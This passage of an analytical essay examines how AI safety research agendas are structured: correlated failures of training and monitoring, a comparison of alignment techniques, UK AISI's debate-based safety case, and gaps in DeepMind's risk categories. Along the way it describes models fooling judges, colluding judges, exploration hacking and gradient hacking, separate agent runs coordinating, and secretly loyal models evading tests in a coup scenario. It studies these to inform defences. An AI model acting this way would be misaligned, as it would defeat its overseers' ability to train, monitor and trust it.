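Now suppose there is a 5% chance of something that defeats both lines, such as a model that has learned to fool every available judge. Each line still fails 10% of the time in total. If *p* is the chance that a line fails when the shared cause is absent, then:

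0.05 + 0.95*p* = 0.10, so *p* ≈ 0.053

If the remaining failures are independent, the chance that both lines fail is:

0.05 + 0.95*p*² ≈ 0.053

Both lines now fail together about 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as before. Testing each line separately would not reveal the difference, because each fails 10% of the time in both cases.

Adding a third line of the same quality would reduce the overall failure rate from 1% to 0.1% if all the failures were independent. If the shared cause defeated the third line too, the rate would fall only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Replacing the second line with one that failed 20% of the time for unrelated reasons would work better. Both lines would then fail together only 2% of the time, even though the new line fails twice as often as the old one.

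DeepMind's two lines of defence, training and monitoring, could both fail because of their AI judges. Training against a judge may teach a model to hide bad behaviour from that judge. If the developer then uses the same judge for monitoring, the judge will miss the behaviour the model learned to hide. Shah and colleagues therefore want monitoring to use different techniques from training as far as possible.

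A misaligned judge might also deliberately ignore bad behaviour by the model it is checking. Shah and colleagues point out that the judge would have to do this reliably, because a judge that caught the model even half the time would probably expose it. Developers can test a judge by slightly altering real outputs to include bad behaviour and seeing whether it reports the behaviour. The test is less useful if the judge can tell the altered outputs from real ones.

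Protections against misuse may also fail together, because a determined attacker will keep looking for a request that gets past all of them. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several detection methods because different methods tend to fail in somewhat different cases. They add that researchers who combined two such methods had not measured how much this helps.

### Which alignment techniques might fail together

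In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They knew of no earlier work devoted to such a comparison.

Debate and iterated amplification, two of the seven techniques, also appear in Christiano's tree. The other five are:

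- *Human feedback*: People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer.
- *AI feedback*: Another AI rates the answers according to written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- *Representation engineering*: Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
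- *Scientist AI*: Developers build a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

The first failure mode is a high *safety tax*, also called the alignment tax. The others are very advanced or suddenly increasing capabilities, deception that appears early in training, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment, tasks that are almost as hard to judge as to do, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.

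Dung and Mai judged each pair by argument, drawing on published research, and did no experiments. For example, they decided that collusion between AI systems is a problem for AI feedback, because the AI giving the ratings might cooperate with the one it is rating, but not for human feedback, because people give the ratings. They thought extreme capabilities could make debate fail because people might be unable to follow the arguments, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans.

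In this version of their results, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to the failure mode:

| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capabilities | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
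| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all take few resources to use, but they have almost the same weaknesses. The last two share all five weaknesses of human feedback and are also vulnerable to collusion. If Dung and Mai are right, a model that learned to deceive early in training might defeat all three methods, even though a tree would make them look like three chances of success under one branch.

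Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost much more. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them, because companies fear falling behind competitors. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only weakness the two share in their table.

That recommendation depends on what "no" means. Representation engineering doesn't rely on anyone judging difficult work, so it gets a "no" for tasks that are hard to judge. But it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace a person's judgement if debate failed. The two techniques do different jobs, and if the goal requires both, a failure of either is enough to cause harm. Dung and Mai assume an OR split when they argue for combining techniques.

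Some of the techniques may be incompatible with each other. Dung and Mai note that debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its skills and its alignment in the same process. Developers today mostly give a model its skills first and align it afterwards. Scientist AI would require a new kind of training. Two techniques can therefore appear under the same OR split even though no developer could use both on the same model.

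The table also records only whether a failure is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose early deception gives each of two techniques a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other. They share a failure mode, but both would fail in only 1% of the cases where early deception occurs. Two techniques can therefore both have a "yes" and still rarely fail together, whereas the shared cause in the arithmetic example always defeated both lines.

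Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and some of their judgements are inconsistent. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark the technique as safe from both. Their results also depend on which failure modes they chose. "Dangerous generalisation" is so broad that two techniques could be vulnerable to it for different reasons.

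The study also doesn't show whether DeepMind's two lines of defence would fail together. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other ways of limiting harm from a misaligned system, so they mostly compared methods from the first line. They think the omitted methods are promising additions because those methods work so differently from the ones compared.

The similarities between the three techniques that need few resources are still the most convincing result, because they have a clear explanation. All three train a model in much the same way, after it has acquired most of its skills, and rely on a supervisor's judgement of its behaviour. Anything that undermines this kind of training is likely to affect all three.

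Even a deliberately varied set of methods may have this problem. Samuel Albanie of DeepMind told Filan that the company's research plan keeps "some diversity in the portfolio" because nobody knows how soon very powerful AI will arrive. But a method that is ready now and one that needs ten more years of research can depend on the same assumption. Someone drawing a tree could make such overlaps visible by writing beside each method what would cause it to fail.

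## Deriving open problems from a safety argument

Christiano's tree divides a goal, and DeepMind's divides kinds of harm. Researchers can also divide a claim, such as "this AI system will not sabotage the research it is helping with". Unlike a heading such as "monitoring", a claim is true or false, so anyone who divides it has to say what would make it true. For example, a homeowner might claim that the cellar will stay dry this winter. That follows if the drain can carry more water than the wettest month on record would bring and the new pipes hold. If nobody has measured the drain's capacity, that is an open problem, and the homeowner knows the answer is needed to support the claim.

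A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. A *safety case sketch* is the whole argument with some claims still unsupported. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) based its alignment agenda on such sketches in May 2025. Its alignment team writes out a promising proposal as a sketch and looks for gaps. It then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an established field, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund experts in that field who don't yet work on alignment.

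The team derives open problems from a safety argument because the links between areas of alignment research are hard to see. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that the argument needs. The team has separated out one problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on this without decoding the entire network, while people who design oversight methods can assume a solution exists and continue their own work.

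Unlike ordinary trees, the diagrams also require a *side-claim* when a writer divides a claim into parts that don't strictly imply it. The side-claim explains why the parts are enough. For the cellar, it would be "water can get in only through the walls or the pipes". Writing that down and looking for evidence might have led someone to think of condensation.

### Why start from honesty

UK AISI began with claims about whether AI systems are honest. A deceptive system could hide information that people need to keep it safe, and many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, or use it for further alignment research without fearing sabotage. The team also thinks honesty is easier to define and check than other aspects of alignment.

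In practice, the agenda's debate work aims at correctness rather than honesty. A system that states a false theorem it believes is honest but incorrect. The agenda lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem because aiming for honesty alone might require weaker assumptions and less computation.

The team also wants *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process will produce a certain property if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau presented these as a middle way between testing today's models, which cannot cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model will never produce unsafe output, which seems very hard. An asymptotic guarantee covers what happens once training has converged, so experiments then have to show that training has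 converged.

Such a guarantee usually allows a small error rate, *ε*. Learning theory treats the errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to make them. It could be right 99.9% of the time and wrong only when an error helps it.

### The debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions that would take a person 5–15 days to answer, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent deliberately reports false results.

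To prevent this, developers train the agent through debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the program. Training rewards the winner, and Buhl and colleagues have another model simulate the human judges.

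The developer must defend four key claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. When both sides play the game well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, *ε′*.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, *ε*, while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

These form an AND split because the safety argument needs both a game that does not reward persuasive falsehoods and an agent that has learned to play it.

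The claims also depend on the same error rate. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in each run, and sabotage would take at least 20 bad ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the developer should expect two per run, well below 20. If one in 100 is bad, the expected number is 20 and the argument fails. The team working on debate therefore needs to know how low an error rate the security team requires, which a tree with separate "oversight" and "security" headings would not show.

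To support the third claim, developers keep running debates about the agent's actions and retraining it during use, so that it remains under the same pressure to be correct as in training. For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They then limit the harm a few errors can cause by isolating the agent, resetting it and having a specially trained "checker" debate each paper several times.

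### From one claim to an open problem

The first key claim leads down to the largest hole in the sketch:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well
  - Players that need only realistic amounts of computation can play it well
  - Training has settled, so small changes no longer help either player
  - The point where it settled is close to the best possible play
    - Training can find such play in a reasonable time
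    - The main thing that could prevent this is exploration hacking
    - Exploration hacking has not happened
      - *Hole: an exploration guarantee*

In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might be able to make a winning counterargument but withhold it to keep people from learning about the flaw it exposes. Its score would level off just as if it had no better argument to try. A flat training curve is therefore evidence that training has converged, but not that it has converged on the intended behavior.

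An *exploration guarantee* would be evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get one, but they suggest several approaches. One is to freeze the first debater and train its opponent further. If the first debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't relying on an argument that a better-trained opponent could defeat. But both debaters are versions of the same agent, so the opponent might hold back as well. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will need new ways of examining a model's internals.

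UK AISI turned this gap into several research tasks. Experimenters could train models to hack their exploration and then try to stop them. Theorists could look for mathematics that shows when training reaches the best solution. Existing proofs mostly cover *convex* problems, which are shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a large neural network is not a convex problem, so going downhill may lead to a point that is not the lowest.

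A problem's place in the sketch also shows what would count as solving it. Researchers have to show that a model isn't forgoing substantial reward on one clearly defined game, which doesn't require defining the vague term "scheming". Showing this helps only if the second key claim is also true, because exploring a bad game more thoroughly can produce worse behaviour.

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank for the claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, which they call "mostly a hunch", and for the claim that small errors don't change the outcome of a debate. But many of the completed boxes contain evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as "a proof" that players with realistic resources can play the game well. Someone looking for missing research would have to read the completed boxes too, because most of it is there.

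### What a complete argument would still assume

Filling every hole in the sketch would not show that advanced AI in general is safe, because the sketch is about a *low-stakes* setting, in which serious harm would take many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet this condition. In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining an agent after its first serious error would be too late. Buhl and colleagues hope that early AGI, working under low-stakes conditions, could do research that makes later systems safe.

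They also assume that the agent is not *extremely* superhuman, so they set aside *gradient hacking*, in which a model uses its knowledge of the training process to manipulate it. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, and work through only one way the agent could cause harm, by producing false research papers. Malicious code and escape from the data centre would need separate arguments.

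The safety argument also makes a deeper assumption about truth. Nobody can directly check answers that are too hard for people, so the argument compares debate with an imaginary process called *M*. This process would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge consider them all, which would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows a single line of reasoning, much as one game of Go between strong players leaves out nearly every possible move but is still evidence of who is better.

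Even if debate were proven to give the same answers as *M*, those answers would be only as reliable as *M*'s. Some true claims may not be defensible by step-by-step argument, such as an experienced researcher's correct judgment that a project won't work. A debater may also be able to defend a false claim by using the same word with different meanings in different branches, if no judge sees both. People can test debate in mathematics, where they know the answers, but it may not work as well on questions whose answers they don't know.

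The fourth claim also requires that separate runs of the agent cannot coordinate, since otherwise each could contribute a few bad actions to a larger plan. The Hugging Face incident, in which supposedly separate agents exchanged messages, is a reason to want strong evidence that runs are isolated. The sketch's data centre is a much more restrictive setting, but its designers would still have to show that the isolation works.

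Even good evidence for all this would show only that the agent is honest in the sense of giving correct answers. Such an agent might still write a paper that contains nothing false but steers readers away from an important line of research. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment as a further research area.

### What happened to the holes

The most developed later work concerns the *obfuscated arguments problem*, debate's main theoretical difficulty, in which an argument contains an error that neither debater can find. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues were counting on a forthcoming protocol to deal with it.

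Brown-Cohen and colleagues published that protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, in June 2025. One AI (Alice) breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other (Bob) gives each a probability. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find the error. If neither player can find the error, Alice can't show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins.

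Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 subclaims to be true and Bob gives each a 99% chance. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice has not made her case, even though she may be unable to fault any of Bob's individual estimates.

This is a problem for honest arguments. If the right figure for each subclaim is 99.9%, the whole argument has a probability of about 90%, so a difference of less than one percentage point in each subclaim decides the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments unstable, and the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For software, she might provide enough tests to show that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each test a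 little.

They prove that an honest Bob will on average beat a dishonest Alice, whether or not the argument is stable, without needing much more computation than she does. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful rather than less safe. But the problem is not completely solved, because nobody knows how many real research questions have stable arguments. UK AISI lists two ways to make progress: measuring how small changes affect actual debates, and finding theorems that turn unstable reasoning into stable reasoning.

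The first version of the paper also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting changes in the probability of each subclaim taken alone, instead of its probability given other subclaims. Anyone who crossed obfuscated arguments off the list in June 2025 was relying on a faulty theorem, so a tree needs to record how well people have checked a solution as well as whether one exists.

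Other theoretical work has addressed how much human judgement debate requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this by the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect in a debate's transcript to reach the right decision, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops another protocol designed to consult people as little as possible. Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work, it represents human judgement as an *oracle*, which the debaters and the judging program can query for a yes-or-no answer. This representation suits mathematical proofs but leaves open how often the people answering the queries are wrong.

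Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. A commenter on the agenda went further, arguing that every human error looks systematic given a detailed enough model of people, so this "subproblem" could grow to the size of the whole alignment problem. A member of the team replied that the team would assume only that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would check whether errors in the worst possible places could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The argument would still depend on an assumption about people, but a weaker one.

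Experiments in 2026 gave mixed results on whether debate helps judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit on tasks such as coding, in which the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. This is encouraging because most earlier successes came from experiments where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) matters for the sketch, which relies on a model to stand in for human judges. A model trained to imitate people might do better than the weaker models in the study, but developers would need to show this.

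None of these papers provides an exploration guarantee, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* still lists exploration as an assumption of the safety case. The team member who replied to the commenter said that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking seem like a larger share of the alignment problem than before. This is a modest benefit of the method. According to the agenda, its open problems in honesty were not new, but the sketch clarified exactly what researchers needed to solve and what they could assume.

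Some of the work has also moved to a new organisation. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the sketch and the prover-estimator paper, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a nonprofit. The nonprofit is called Resolution, and 80,000 Hours introduces him as its cofounder and chief scientist. In its founding post, Resolution argues that no large organisation is devoted to alignment theory.

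### Which problems received money

UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, a fund that offers alignment problems to researchers in many disciplines. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

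More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the team shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then, February 2026, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 if all the money went to those 60 projects.

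The announcement describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit, is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and memory affect the behaviour of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution.

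The last of these comes closest to addressing a hole in the debate sketch, because a developer who could predict where training would settle would have better evidence for the first key claim. Scientist AI is a different approach to alignment and has its own holes. The three examples were chosen to illustrate the range of the portfolio, so they don't show how much money went to research on exploration hacking or human error.

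Further funding is less certain. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

In its introduction on the forum LessWrong, The Alignment Project explains that its list of research areas covers some in more detail than others mainly because its teams and their collaborators had already worked on them. It warns readers not to take the detail as "a signal about which areas we believe are more important". It gives debate and scalable oversight as an example, since many of the alignment questions concern them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeats the general warning and says the team wants to bring other areas up to the same level.

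The warning matters because sketching a safety argument for a method lengthens the list of known problems under it. Buhl and colleagues sketched the argument for one method and found dozens of claims, possible objections and missing pieces of evidence. A method without a sketch may appear as a single line, even if its argument has just as many gaps.

### Other arguments for the same conclusion

Debate is one of several possible bases for a safety case. In DeepMind's safety paper, Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety case. A developer can argue from *inability*, that the system isn't capable of the harm; from *supervision*, that oversight would prevent it; from *incentives*, that training rewarded the right behaviour; or from *understanding*, using knowledge of how the system works. Buhl and colleagues class their sketch of a safety case based on debate as an incentives argument.

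The four kinds form an OR split, since one sound argument would be enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each had flaws. But their own sketch shows that keeping the arguments independent may be hard. They set aside gradient hacking because the agent isn't capable of it, and suggest a similar reason for trusting the simulated judges. Both are inability arguments, which weaken as AI improves. The exploration guarantee will probably require understanding the model's internals, so if interpretability research fails, the incentives argument could fail along with the understanding argument.

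In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Whether these are alternatives depends on the safety claim being made. If containment alone would stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, good training is a backup, as in DeepMind's lines of defence. But if the system needs wide access to do its job, containment alone can't support the safety case, and the developer may need both training and monitoring.

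The Alignment Research Center (ARC) handles this ambiguity differently. Its post *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents the organisation's work as a diagram of problems, with intent alignment at the top. An arrow means only that solving one problem should help to solve another. The subproblems form an AND split in some cases and an OR split in others, according to a footnote.

One path through the diagram begins with *heuristic explanations*, which are meant to account for a network's behaviour without the rigour of a full proof. They could help researchers tell whether a model is producing an output for its usual reasons, and so detect backdoors. They might also help estimate the probability of a very rare, harmful output. These two uses look like alternative routes to the same goal, but ARC needs both a formal definition of a good explanation and an efficient way to find one. The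 same arrow could represent either relationship, so a reader can't tell from the arrows alone which unsolved problem would block the whole plan.

The diagram also became outdated quickly. A later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that ARC's agenda developed considerably over about 15 months, and that the earlier overview omits much of what ARC now considers central.

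## Checking whether the branches cover the goal

Anyone who uses a tree to find missing research needs to know whether its branches cover the goal. The branches of the first cellar tree did not. The easy ways to guarantee coverage often produce branches that don't help researchers think of methods.

### Splitting with yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question gives an exhaustive split. For example, either somebody intends a harm or nobody does, so these two branches cover every harm from AI, including unforeseen ones.

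When a yes-or-no question divides a problem, the "no" side is usually the one that groups unrelated cases. Methods such as vetting users fit under "Somebody intends the harm". But "Nobody intends the harm" includes power cuts, biased loan decisions and a gradual loss of human control, which have little in common except that nobody wanted them. It is effectively a residual branch. Asking whether one AI system caused the harm would divide it further, but that question also has a "no" side, which may have the same problem.

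In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) conclude that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. They give the extreme example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would put every risk into one of two groups without teaching anyone anything.

The guarantee also fails if the question has no clear answer. Critch and Russell criticise a 2015 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy that classified dangers partly by whether they arose intentionally or by mistake. They say it was not exhaustive because it depended on the assumption that the creators of an AI system share one intention. If several companies' systems interact to cause harm, there may be no shared intention. The question "did any creator intend the harm?" would have a clear answer, but its "no" branch would include both one company's programming error and a market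 crash that no single company could have prevented.

### Covering risks and covering methods

Splitting the cellar problem into liquid and vapour covers the risks, but it doesn't list the ways of dealing with vapour, such as running a dehumidifier, insulating the floor and keeping the door shut in summer. A tree can therefore cover every risk and still leave out many of the methods.

A method can also cover a risk that nobody listed. For example, a company that monitors its AI for signs of misalignment might catch an AI that is secretly working for one of the company's executives.

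Preventing harm usually requires dealing with every serious risk, so leaving one off the list can defeat the whole plan. Leaving out a method often matters less, because another may do the same job. A householder with a good dehumidifier, for example, may never need insulation. But someone looking for neglected research also wants to find the unlisted methods, and asking about risks won't reveal them. Splitting methods into "change the AI system" and "change something else" would cover every method, but the second branch would be very broad, including everything from vaccine stocks to treaties.

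### A test with eight cases

DeepMind defines misuse, misalignment and mistakes partly by who intends the harm and what the AI knows. One way to test their coverage is to write out every combination of answers. The following test does not come from DeepMind or any other published source. It uses three questions:

- Does the developer intend the harm?
- Does the user intend it?
- Does the AI know about it, in DeepMind's wide sense of "know"?

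Three yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. In the examples below, an AI company has supplied a system that runs a city's water network. The user is the network's manager, and the harm is that one district loses its water supply.

| Case | Developer intends it? | User intends it? | AI knows? | Example | DeepMind's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | The AI closes a valve because nobody told it about a repair | Mistake |
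| 2 | No | No | Yes | The AI cuts off the district to meet a cost target | Misalignment |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | The manager tells the AI that the district's main pipe is disused | Misuse |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | The manager orders the AI to cut off the district, and it obeys | Misuse and misalignment |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | The company's leaders give the AI a false map of the pipes | None |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | The leaders train the AI to cut off the district on a certain date | None |
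| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | The leaders and the manager plan the harm together and deceive the AI | None |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The leaders and the manager plan it together, and the AI obeys | None |

The same result follows from logic. Let *D*, *U* and *K* stand for "the developer intends the harm", "the user intends it" and "the AI knows about it". Leaving aside the finer conditions on mistakes, the three areas together are:

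(¬*D* ∧ *U*) ∨ (¬*D* ∧ *K*) ∨ (¬*D* ∧ ¬*U* ∧ ¬*K*) ⇔ ¬*D*

They cover every case in which the developer does not intend the harm, and no others.

The details of DeepMind's paper mostly support this reading. In case 3, the AI doesn't know about the harm, so the short definition of a mistake would also fit. But Shah and colleagues add in their detailed discussion that a harm counts as a mistake only if the user neither asked for it nor intended it. Case 4 is therefore the only one they cover twice.

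Case 1 is less certain than the table suggests, because a mistake must be a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. "Directly" has to be read loosely, since the AI that recommended glue on pizza could harm only someone who took its advice. The word "short" causes more difficulty. Suppose an AI adds slightly too much of a chemical to the water for ten years, and neither the AI nor anyone else realises. This is too slow to be a mistake, and it is a structural risk under only one of the paper's two descriptions. It fits the later description, which covers slow harms that no human or AI intends, but not the summary, because fixing this one AI would have prevented the poisoning.

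The later description also rules out cases 5 to 8, because the developer intends the harm. DeepMind's diagram describes structural risks as having no single agent at fault, which fits a plot poorly. The summary alone might seem to include a plot by a dozen executives if it could continue without any one of them, because the summary doesn't mention intention. One of the paper's examples, that AI could make dictatorships more stable, fits the later description poorly, since a dictator presumably intends to stay in power. At most, structural risks include the social conditions that make a plot like the executives' easier.

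DeepMind doesn't claim that its areas are exhaustive, so the four empty rows don't contradict the paper. But DeepMind's plan aims to avoid severe harm to humanity, with no exception for harm that developers intend.

A separate branch for harm that the developer intends would close the gap and make it clearer that someone other than the developer's leaders has to control part of the defence. Widening "misuse" to include this harm would also cover all eight cases, but the category would no longer group problems with similar remedies, because the developer controls DeepMind's main methods against misuse, such as monitoring and vetting users.

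One weakness of the test is that it puts a developer who foresees a disaster and doesn't care in the same rows as one who took every precaution, because neither intends the harm. Another is that it assumes a developer has one intention. If an engineer secretly alters the AI against company policy, the engineer could count as a malicious user, since Shah and colleagues treat modifying a system as using it. If the chief executive does the same without telling the board, it is unclear whose intention is the developer's.

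### Harm that developers intend

Researchers have studied these cases, though without using such a table. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report on how a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. The forum post *AI-enabled coups* summarises the report and says that leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt this.

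The report identifies three things that would make such a coup easier:

- **A loyal AI workforce.** Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would no longer depend on their consent.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could build an AI that appears to serve its users or the law but really serves one person. If that AI helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
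- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or breaking into computers. They might not need to control a whole army with it, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

The post includes a short story that combines all three. The head of a government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty into every new system, and outside testers cannot find it. The armed forces then deploy those systems, and he uses military robots to surround the White House.

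Several of the proposed defences, such as monitoring AI systems and preventing insiders from tampering with training, already appear in DeepMind's plan. The difference is in who must be able to use them, because a leader planning a coup could switch off the company's own monitoring but not government oversight. The post accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the defences, but argues that some would be hard to remove and that others might prevent the opportunity for a coup from arising.

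The post calls the risk of a human takeover comparable in importance to that of an AI takeover but "much more neglected". It adds that this neglect would make work on the risk worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad. A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers. Suppose it would, and that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover were otherwise 30%, preventing the human takeover would raise the expected loss from 10% to 30%.

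Another commenter replied that this assumes a coup is as likely to replace a good outcome as an AI takeover. Anyone attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems with great power while hiding the plan from people who might supervise those systems, which would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take over. If the AI handed power back to the plotter, alignment was probably already going well. This reply weakens the objection, but both commenters' arguments show that work on this branch could affect the risk of AI takeover. More independent audits would probably reduce both risks, while other measures might reduce one and increase the other.

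Later work concentrates on case 6. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. They report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties can escape tests that look only at inputs and outputs. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists five research directions from the paper, including building secretly loyal models to study and measuring how well existing defences work on them.

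This work came before the eight-case test, and the test's question about the developer's intention is much easier to think of once others have written about coups. The empty rows therefore show a gap in DeepMind's definitions, but they are not evidence that anyone would have found the problem first by filling in a table.

### Critch and Russell's tree

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell attempted full coverage in a taxonomy that predates both DeepMind's paper and the report on coups. They wanted to classify every societal-scale harm from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Their tree has five questions in a fixed order. Each "no" leads to a type of risk, and each "yes" leads to the next question.

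| Question | Type of risk if the answer is "no" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the text leaks |
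| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious |
| Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system despite warnings that it harms users |
| Are the creators mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Someone adapts delivery drones to carry explosives |

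If every answer is "yes", the risk is type 6, state weaponisation.

Asking the questions in order keeps the tree to six types, whereas answering all five for every case would give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The drawback is that an early "no" skips the later questions. Suppose criminals write a program to rob one bank, and it unexpectedly brings down the whole banking system. They did not expect a major impact on society, so this is type 2, "bigger than expected", even though they intended harm.

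The tree also depends on the creators' intentions rather than the users'. If a criminal misuses an ordinary chatbot, the harm might therefore come under type 3 or type 4, depending on what the chatbot's creators expected. But Critch and Russell's discussion of type 5 includes AI that falls into the wrong hands, which suggests that they would put this case there. Treating anyone who modifies an AI as its new creator could resolve the conflict, but not if the criminal used the chatbot unchanged.

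Unlike DeepMind's areas, this tree has a branch, type 5, for a company leader who builds an AI to seize power. But the description of type 5 mentions terrorism and fighting law enforcement, and the main technical proposal is to scramble a program's code so that hackers can't remove its safeguards. A company leader could release a version without safeguards, so the branch covers this risk without suggesting a method for it. The discussion of states is more useful here because it proposes research on how several parties could share control of a powerful AI system.

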